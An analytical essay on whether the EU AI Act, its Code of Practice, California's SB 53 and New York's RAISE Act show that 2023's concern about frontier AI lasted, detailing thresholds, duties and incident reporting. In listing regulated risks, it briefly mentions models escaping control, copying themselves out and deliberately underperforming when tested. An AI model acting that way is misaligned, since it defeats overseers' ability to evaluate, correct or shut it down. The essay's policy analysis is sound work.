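# Do the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act show that the 2023 surge of concern about frontier AI lasted?

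## The 2023 surge of attention and the rules that followed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks, while older AI systems usually did one job. In 2023 several governments began to treat frontier models as a possible source of catastrophe. By 2025 most of those governments preferred to talk about investment and adoption. Yet four sets of rules now deal with frontier models directly: the European Union's AI Act, the Code of Practice that accompanies it, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). Whether they show that the concern of 2023 lasted is disputed, and the dispute depends a good deal on the order of events.

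### The surge and the retreat

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites polling that found 58 percent of US adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its release. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems. AI researchers and company heads signed it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) records that other researchers, including Timnit Gebru, attacked the letter's focus on long-term risk.

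On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a second letter, a single sentence that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. All three met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Sunak announced one in June.

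Much of the official response then came within a single week. On 30 October President Biden issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *The UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity* (Forrester, 2023) puts attendance at around 150 representatives of governments, companies and universities. The governments present issued a declaration that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models.

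In 2022 France had proposed extending the EU's draft AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing the extension. Kraus links the reversal to Mistral, a French AI start-up whose co-founder Cédric O had been Emmanuel Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments, but the hosts also put innovation on the agenda, an early sign of the shift that *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.

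Governments broke openly with the 2023 focus on safety after Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In February the third summit met in Paris as the "AI Action Summit", where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Commission withdrew a planned directive on liability for AI. Kraus found that the G7 leaders' June statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". He attributes much of the change to the Trump administration, but not all of it, since the French reversal came a year before Trump's election. Competition with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI made money also contributed.

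Some of the worry came back in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces renewed concern in the White House to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model that April. The administration considered a government review of models before release but settled in June for a voluntary scheme.

### Three claims inside one

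The shallow-surge claim is that official attention to frontier AI safety in 2023 was brief, came from a small elite without a wider base, and left little that lasts. Each of these three points can be true without the others. A short burst of attention can lead to a statute, and so can a campaign that nobody outside a few offices noticed.

The surge's brevity is the easiest point to document. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, writes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that policymakers' interest "has waxed and waned dramatically". Her best illustration is the change in the summ
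its' title between Bletchley and Paris. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, admits to having underestimated the speed of the realignment. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* reached its verdict on the industry even earlier, in May 2024, the week Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI.

This is good evidence about summits and Washington, but weaker evidence about the civil servants and agencies working below that level. The institutes kept testing models under their new names. In late 2024 Anton Leicht, a policy researcher otherwise gloomy about the period, noted in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that Britain's new Labour government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments. Whittlestone's "waxed and waned" also allows for interest to return, and the White House's behaviour in 2026 looks more like a return than part of a single burst.

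The charge of elitism rests partly on funding. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new, well-funded groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, a movement whose chief worries include an AI catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, that a handful of donors has put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. It also reported that Open Philanthropy objected.

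Leicht's argument is more interesting because he wants safety policy to succeed. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit, he says advocates won in 2023 by getting experts in front of leaders such as Sunak when politicians knew they did not understand AI. He calls this the result of a "decision to be an elite movement". This approach stopped working once politicians believed they understood the subject, and advocates had no voter support to rely on instead.

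In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70 percent agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of a Harvard audience, sets that result beside a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom about 40 percent agreed. The samples and dates differ too much for a proper comparison, but the worry hardly seems confined to the highly educated. Leicht's answer is that people agree when a pollster raises AI safety but don't mention it when asked which issues matter to them. That seems right, and it narrows the claim to saying that a small group put the issue on the agenda and a large public agreed without caring much. The resistance also had its own elite, as a former French minister's part in Mistral shows.

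In December 2024, Leicht concluded that two years of effort had not produced "sufficiently binding and lasting measures so far". He considered SB 1047 dead, Biden's order doomed and the EU Act unpopular in the countries that mattered most for AI, though he made an exception for the safety institutes. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tougher regulation of the industry, similarly argued that most work under the safety label had been voluntary and led by industry, and that the "superficial consensus on guardrails" of 2023 fell away as soon as politics changed. Even Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an investor's essay that welcomed the cooler debate, acknowledged that 2023 had left new institutions and research behind. But these assessments all predate the Code of Practice, SB 53 and the signed RAISE Act. After the Paris summit, Leicht even advised advocates against another fight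 in the California legislature, because he thought the likely gains did not justify the political damage.

California legislated anyway, and so a reply became possible. CSIS sees in the later laws "signs of an emerging consensus" on what frontier developers must do. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* makes a related case against the picture of a full American retreat. It counts nine state bills on developers' transparency, California's and New York's included, of which Democrats proposed four, Republicans four and a bipartisan pair of sponsors one. For Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, SB 53 could serve as a blueprint for other governments. (Singer was a lead writer of the expert report on which the law draws, as the article discloses.)

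The reply is relevant to whether the concern lasted, but it does little to answer the charge of elitism. CSIS says the rules are similar because many of the same people worked on them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Civil society groups took part on both continents, some with money from the same philanthropies. A defender of the 2023 surge can call this a consensus of experts, while Weiss-Blatt would presumably see it as the network she describes.

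### What the rules apply to

The laws define frontier models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is useful for this because developers can count it before anyone knows what a model can do, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Biden's 2023 executive order set a compute threshold. The order is no longer in effect, but according to CSIS, its threshold remains the reference point for most US state bills and served as a benchmark for EU negotiators.

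It is a crude measure. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Outsiders also have to estimate the figures, and they disagree. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no existing model reached the threshold, while CSIS lists three that did, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

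In the American laws, "catastrophic risk" means the chance that a frontier model will contribute to mass casualties or enormous economic damage by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. It does not cover everyday harms such as bias in a hiring tool. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader and includes, for example, large-scale manipulation of people.

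### The order of events

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Applied | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models) | April 2021 | June 2024; in force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models |
| EU Code of Practice | Drafting began in autumn 2024 | Published 10 July 2025 | August 2025, for companies that sign | Voluntary; the Commission enforces the Act, from 2 August 2026 |
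| SB 53 (California) | January 2025; wider transparency duties added in July 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | Passed 12 June 2025; signed December 2025; amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, some nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The Act as a whole therefore cannot have been a swift response to the debates of 2023, which is how *Setting the AI Agenda* presents European legislation. Even the idea of covering general-purpose models was already under discussion in 2022. The surge could still have influenced the final form of those provisions, which negotiators settled in the months around the Bletchley summit.

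The other three measures raise the opposite difficulty, because they arrived after official interest had faded. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Forrester's *AI Regulations Clear Major Hurdles On Both Sides Of The Atlantic* reports that the Commission refused industry's request to "stop the clock" on the Act. The Commission published the Code that same month. Newsom signed SB 53 seven months after Vance's speech in Paris.

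### Two readings of the same rules

This timing is the best evidence that the commitment lasted. These legislators acted when the federal government was hostile, the summits had dropped the word "safety" and companies were lobbying hard against the bill in New York, whereas laws passed at the height of a panic may reflect only the panic. Brookings describes SB 53 as turning a patchwork of voluntary promises into a system with concrete duties and penalties. A company that quietly abandons its own safety framework (the document in which it explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk) now risks a lawsuit from the state, where before it risked only embarrassment. Once governments have an office that receives reports and a law they can amend, they can build on both when alarm next rises.

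The rival reading is that only a weakened form of transparency survived, chosen because it placed little burden on the industry. CSIS itself observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Brookings agrees that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow, and Anthropic endorsed the bill in part for that reason. The law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and keep to it but, as Singer and Phillips-Robins note, lets the developer set the standards in it. Legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits before the bill passed. On this view, the bills could pass in a hostile climate because they no longer required much, and their passage shows what the largest developers were willing to accept.

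## What a law passed after a surge can show

Both readings assume that a law is evidence about the attention that came before it. Political scientists have studied this link for more than half a century, mostly in American cases such as poverty, pollution and nuclear power. Their findings complicate both readings, because laws and agencies often outlive the public's interest, and some last without achieving much.

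### What remains when attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account in *Up and down with ecology* (1972), which describes an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. Experts worry about a problem before anyone else notices it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which at first believes that government can fix the problem quickly. People gradually realise that a real solution would be expensive and would take benefits away from some people, often millions. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue replaces it. After that, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

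But Downs also wrote that the agencies and programmes governments create at the height of public interest "almost always persist", and that they often have some effect after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up for its War on Poverty and which still existed in 1972, when poverty was no longer a central issue. Congress replaced the office in 1975, but some of its programmes outlasted it. Head Start, a preschool scheme for poor children, still runs today.

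AI risk only partly fits Downs's theory. He expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, that arise from arrangements benefiting many or powerful people, and that are no longer exciting. AI meets the second condition, since companies and users benefit from it. But the feared catastrophe lies in the future and would hurt more than a minority, and the subject can still become exciting again, as the White House's reaction to Mythos showed.

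Downs relied on his own impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in data on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas they list as peaking in the 1940s or 1960s, where they could compare the periods before and after, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. The exact figure deserves some caution, because one of the five, education, peaks in the 1970s in their own table. They also counted reorganisations, which may change little, but new agencies also tended to be more common after the peak. They explain, plausibly, that once an agency exists, nobody has to argue again that the problem is the government's business, and the agency's staff and clients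 have something to defend.

If governments normally keep what they create during a burst of attention, a law would be expected to survive whether the concern behind it was deep or shallow. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence against the claim that the surge was shallow. It does count against the narrower claim that the surge left little that lasts, but how much depends on what the law does.

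### Laws that mainly reassure

The political scientist Murray Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, argued that much regulation works mainly by calming people down. Decades of studies had found that antitrust laws and utility commissions gave consumers very little protection, and that the agencies often ended up serving the companies they supervised. Edelman argued that these laws survived because politicians still won votes by supporting them and anxious people wanted to believe that someone was protecting them. Consumers could rarely tell which price ceilings or product standards helped them and which hurt them. Similarly, he wrote, the passage of pollution laws gave worried people a sense of victory, though it was usually far from clear that the laws came with the money or the will to enforce them.

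Edelman had made a stronger version of the argument in a 1964 book chapter, which Econlib (2010) quotes at length. He claimed that the provisions of a regulatory law that least affect how resources are distributed get the most publicity. He also thought that organised groups could take more for themselves once such a law had reassured everyone else. If he was right, a weak law can be worse than no law, because it removes the pressure for a stronger one.

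A bill can be symbolic even if its sponsors are sincere. According to Edelman, the most powerful political symbols come from people who believe in them.

Frontier AI combines public anxiety with technical obscurity, which Edelman thought made symbolic laws attractive. Hardly any voters could judge whether a developer's safety framework is any good. But his theory also requires an alarmed public for the law to calm, and Leicht observes that people seldom raise AI safety unprompted, which suggests there was little alarm to calm. The American laws may have reassured legislators and advocates more than voters, if they reassured anyone.

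The theory also makes it too easy to dismiss any law as merely symbolic. The Econlib essay treated Elizabeth Warren's role in a new consumer finance agency as symbolic, and a commenter asked why financial interests were fighting her if that was so. Another suggested that they might only be pretending to fight her. Such a dispute can't be settled without evidence that is hard to fake, such as a company changing a profitable practice.

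### Why some reforms last and others wear away

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, their plan for a book on American policy-making, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) studied eight issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco. Policy on these issues changed slowly for long periods and then very quickly in short bursts, which could shape what government did for decades. Enthusiasm for a new technology, or concern about a problem, let an industry and friendly officials build institutions that suited them. Those institutions looked secure but collapsed when public opinion changed, as it did on nuclear power between the 1950s and the 1970s.

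So both persistence and industry control have limits. For AI, their work suggests that an office that receives safety reports could become the basis for a stricter regulator, or its officials could come to accommodate developers, and nobody could tell from the text of the law which would happen.

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, studied what happens to reforms after they become law. According to the university's summary of his book *Reforms at Risk*, the reforms that last break up the group of interests that previously controlled the issue. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that a durable law creates groups with a stake in keeping it, encourages businesses to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weakens its opponents. The 1988 reform of Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, instead created opponents. Elderly people had to pay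 premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. They protested, and the reform was soon repealed.

A law can also survive even after being weakened considerably. Patashnik's example is the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. It withstood ten years of Republican opposition, but its opponents removed the individual mandate and several of the measures that economists had considered most important for controlling costs.

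Patashnik warns that a law is likely to run into trouble if it spreads its benefits thinly and concentrates its costs on a few. Laws on frontier AI fit this pattern. Their benefit is that a catastrophe doesn't happen, which nobody will notice, while a handful of very rich companies bear the cost. A law can avoid this problem by costing those companies almost nothing. It may then last for decades because nobody has a reason to attack it, so its survival would be poor evidence of commitment.

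A modest law may still prepare government for a stricter one. Econofact cites the American environmental laws of the 1980s that introduced tradable pollution permits. Those laws gave government a body of experts and a working system, which later cap-and-trade proposals for greenhouse gases drew on. The proposals have not succeeded nationally, but they influenced what some states did. Officials who administer a law that requires little of AI developers could likewise gain the experience to administer a stricter one.

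### Four tests

Four questions can help distinguish durable commitment from passing alarm: whether the surge caused the law, whether the law places a burden on the firms it regulates, whether anyone enforces it, and whether it survives attempts to weaken or repeal it.

A law that would have passed anyway is no evidence about the surge. Work on the EU's AI Act began before ChatGPT was released, so the relevant provisions are those that negotiators added or rewrote afterwards. A delay between the surge and a law is only weak evidence against a causal link. Peters and Hogwood compared federal activity with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. Federal activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, and in the following decade in four more. Governments evidently tend to act late, though decades are a crude unit for a surge that lasted perhaps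 a year and a half.

A law burdens a firm to the extent that it makes the firm act differently from how it would have acted without the law. A duty to publish a safety framework is a small burden for a developer that already publishes one. The same duty may become a larger burden later, if competition makes the developer want to drop a promise and the law prevents it. Lobbying against a bill is some evidence that companies expect it to burden them, though they also fight harmless bills because they fear what the next one might require.

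Enforcement should be tested separately because the political contest continues after a law passes, usually with fewer people watching. Lavertu (2013), in a study of 19 policy issues between 1947 and 1992, links low public attention to laws that leave more discretion to the executive, which interest groups that lost in the legislature can use. Patashnik similarly told the Niskanen Center that opponents of environmental laws often dilute them afterwards through courts and lobbying. A lack of fines could mean that the regulator is idle or that companies are complying, and in the EU the power to fine is still new. A well-documented violation that brings no response would be much more informative.

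Patashnik cites a study of American federal programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. It found that in its first ten years a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of either ending or changing markedly, and about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. At 4.5 percent a year, a new programme has about a 95 percent chance of getting through its first year intact, but only about a 63 percent chance of getting through ten. These figures apply only loosely to state regulation. Still, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are so young that their remaining on the books is close to what one would expect of any law. A determined attempt at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would test their durability far better than the passage of time has.

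### Three kinds of duty

How burdensome a law is depends largely on the kind of duty it imposes. A disclosure duty requires a business to publish or report something. A restaurant, for example, may have to list allergens on its menu, but it can still put peanuts in every dish. A procedural duty requires the business to carry out some step, whatever the result, such as checking the fridge every morning and writing down the temperature. An outcome duty requires it to keep risk below some level, or not to sell a product that exceeds that level. The restaurant has to keep its fridge below a fixed temperature, and if it doesn't, it cannot serve the meat.

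The equivalents for an AI developer would be publishing a safety framework, commissioning an outside audit, and withholding a model that is too dangerous. Only an outcome duty directly forbids the harmful act, but the strength of all three duties depends on their details. A menu that lists allergens can drive away customers, an inspector can use a temperature log as evidence, and an outcome duty with a vague limit may be impossible to enforce.

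SB 53's framework requirement combines these types of rule. A developer writes its own safety framework, must publish it and faces a penalty for breaking it. This binds the developer, but it also gives a careful one a reason to promise less than before.

### How far a law should change one's mind

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. Here the hypotheses are that commitment to frontier AI safety is durable and that it is shallow. The ratio converts the odds one held before into the odds one should hold afterwards:

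odds after = odds before × (probability of the law if commitment is durable ÷ probability of the law if it is shallow)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a weak law is 0.8 if commitment is durable and 0.5 if it is shallow, and that the probability of a costly law that the government enforces is 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. Nobody has measured the real probabilities.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of durable commitment, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
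|---|---|---|---|
| Weak law | 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 | 62% | 29% |
| Costly, enforced law | 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 | 83% | 56% |

In a hypothetical set of 200 countries that have each had a surge of concern, 100 have durable commitment and 100 do not. A weak law passes in 80 of the first group and 50 of the second, so 80 of the 130 countries with a weak law, or 62 percent, have durable commitment. The costly law passes in 50 of the first group and 10 of the second, so 50 of the 60 countries with that law, or 83 percent, have durable commitment. The costly law is therefore much better evidence of durable commitment, although it is rarer in both groups.

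Most of the disagreement about the AI laws is over the second probability in the ratio, the chance that shallow concern would produce such a law. Someone persuaded by Edelman would say that shallow concern often produces weak laws. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the result from 62 percent to 53 percent. A defender of the laws would reply that in the hostile climate of 2025, even a weak law was unlikely without real commitment. Lowering the probability to 0.3 raises the result to 73 percent.

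### Copies and failures

The ratio can be multiplied across the three laws only if each law is separate evidence. In that case, three weak laws at 1.6 each would give a combined ratio of about 4.1 and a probability of 80 percent. When one legislature copies another, the copy's ratio depends on how likely the copy was, once the original existed, under durable and under shallow commitment. If it was equally likely under both, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 62 percent, however many copies follow.

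New York's RAISE Act is only partly independent of SB 53. The legislature voted for it before SB 53 became law, so that vote cannot have copied a finished California statute. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, making the final text much less independent than the original vote. CSIS also noted overlap among the people behind the various rules, which is a further reason to count the three laws as fewer than three independent pieces of evidence.

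The calculation should also include bills that failed. Suppose that the 80 durable and 50 shallow countries above are all those that passed a law of any strength, and that 50 of the durable countries and 10 of the shallow ones passed a costly law and enforced it. That leaves 30 durable countries and 40 shallow ones with only a weak law. If a country considered a strict bill, rejected it and passed a weak one, the probability that its commitment is durable is therefore 43 percent, below the even odds assumed at the start. Anyone who counts SB 53 but ignores the veto of SB 1047 leaves out this evidence against durable commitment.

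A majority vote for a strict bill is some evidence of commitment, even if the bill never becomes law. SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature before the governor vetoed it. Legislators also introduce many bills that they never expect to pass, and the death of one of those in committee means little.

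## What European law requires of the most capable models

The AI Act regulates "providers", meaning those who develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. A Californian company is a provider if it offers its model to Europeans through an app, a download or a cloud service. Every provider has a few duties, mostly about documentation, and providers of the most capable models have several more. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them all.

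### Which models the stricter rules cover

The stricter rules apply to any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, and it is hard to apply directly, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust this threshold when changes in technology make that necessary. The Commission uses a figure a hundred times lower, 10^23 FLOP, as a guide to which models are general-purpose.

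Under the Act's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers often learn this well before training ends, because they have to reserve computing power in advance, as the EU AI Act's *Recital 112* notes. The provider can argue that its model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

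The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. According to its guidance, it can consider how the model performs in tests, how many people use it and what tools it can operate. This partly makes up for compute being a crude measure. But the Commission has to notice the model and justify designating it, whereas the compute threshold puts the work on the provider.

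Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly avoid a provider's obligations, because they become providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP of further training. Even above it, the Commission expects them to document only what they changed.

### The duties in the Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act lists the duties of all providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 55 adds four for providers of models with systemic risk. The table sorts them into disclosure, procedural and outcome duties.

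| Duty | Article | Who has it | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model that crosses the threshold | 52 | Systemic risk only | Disclosure, to the regulator |
| Keep technical documentation and hand it over on request | 53 | All providers, with an open-source exemption | Procedural, plus disclosure to the regulator |
| Inform companies that build products on the model | 53 | All providers, with an open-source exemption | Disclosure, to customers |
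| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | 53 | All providers | Procedural |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | All providers | Disclosure, to the public |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards | 55 | Systemic risk only | Procedural |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55 | Systemic risk only | Procedural, plus an outcome duty with no stated level |
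| Report serious incidents | 55 | Systemic risk only | Disclosure, to the regulator |
| Ensure adequate cybersecurity | 55 | Systemic risk only | Outcome, with an undefined standard |

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that lets anyone download such a model has the same duties as one that keeps its model on its own servers.

"Assess and mitigate" is the most important entry and the hardest to classify, because it combines a procedure, assessing a risk, with a result, reducing it. A provider that studied a serious risk and then did nothing would break the law. But Article 55 doesn't specify how far the risk has to fall, or what level of cybersecurity is "adequate".

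Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing and using it. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission's guidelines narrow that exclusion by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act still applies less clearly to a model that a developer keeps in-house than to one it sells.

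### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 fills less than a page, and a company could reasonably ask what counts as a proper evaluation or a serious incident. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* answers many such questions. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, deal with the duties in Article 53.

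A company that signs begins by writing a safety framework. It divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, it must review whether the framework is still adequate and record any times it did not follow the framework.

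The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory:

- helping someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause such an accident;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

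It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include discrimination and the concentration of power.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm might happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse them. They must also guard against a model deliberately doing badly because it can tell it is being tested. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The final estimate can be a range of probabilities or a single word such as "moderate", which makes it hard to compare companies' estimates.

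In its clearest requirement about outcomes, the Code then allows the company to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, after allowing a margin for error. If it doesn't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary it must restrict the model, withhold it or take it off the market.

Independent outside experts must also evaluate the model. The company chooses them, but they cannot depend on it financially. The company can skip this evaluation if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe, or if it searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as a further source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free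 access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

The company must put all of this in a Model Report and justify its decision to proceed. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine the raw material themselves. The company must also state what would make its justification fail, and it may redact only what national security law requires. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

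The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. A developer can therefore release its model as soon as it has made its own decision and filed the paperwork. The Code doesn't create a licence like the approval a drug company needs from a regulator before it sells a new medicine.

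The Code also requires companies to protect unreleased models from theft. At a minimum, they must plan for disloyal insiders and for outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must plan for a hostile government, which could spend far more, only if they should expect one to attack.

The deadline for a company's first report of an incident depends on the harm. It runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

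| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Because these deadlines are short and the company may not yet understand what happened, the first report doesn't have to contain a full analysis of the cause.

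### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, explains them in its framework and applies them to its own model. Neither Article 55 nor the Code sets a limit, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and tests show that each could help a biology student reproduce a known pathogen but could not help anyone design a new one. Company A's framework rules out either kind of help unless strong safeguards are in place, while Company B's applies that rule only to help with new pathogens. Company A has to add safeguards or hold its model back, but Company B could release its model immediately and still comply with its framework.

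Company B would have trouble defending that framework, however. The Code's description of biological risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people, which help with a known pathogen might do. Company B must also explain in writing why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office can tell it that they don't. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company can't write a framework with no further limits.

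A company can also change the level of risk it accepts later. It has to record how and why it changed the framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. That makes it harder to loosen a promise quietly, but nothing in the Code forbids it outright. Companies are therefore free to set the level, within limits that depend on officials understanding the subject well enough to reject a bad justification.

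A reasonable argument for leaving the level open is that the science of measuring these risks is young, and a number written into law in 2024 might have been meaningless by 2026. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation could learn from decades of operating records, which AI regulators don't have. But the company making the judgement also profits from the release, and competition gives it a reason to judge leniently.

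### A voluntary code attached to a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but all providers of models with systemic risk must comply with Article 55. Following the Code is one way to show that they do. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

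A company that doesn't sign the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. It would have to design its own system for evaluating models, reducing risks, reporting incidents and protecting its servers, and persuade officials that the system satisfies the Act. A company can also sign only part of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

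A company that signs the Code could still be found in breach of the AI Act, because Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Once a European technical standard exists, companies that follow it would be formally presumed to comply, and they could then no longer rely on the Code.

The AI Office promised that until August 2026 it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which presumably helps a company that kept them. But the list of offences that can lead to a fine covers breaches of the Act and doesn't mention breaches of the Code. If a signatory skipped an external evaluation, the Commission would still have to show that the company had failed in its legal duty to evaluate the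 model or mitigate its risks. The broken commitment would be useful evidence, since the company had accepted the Code as a reasonable way of meeting that duty.

### What the Commission can do

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents a provider has drawn up and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

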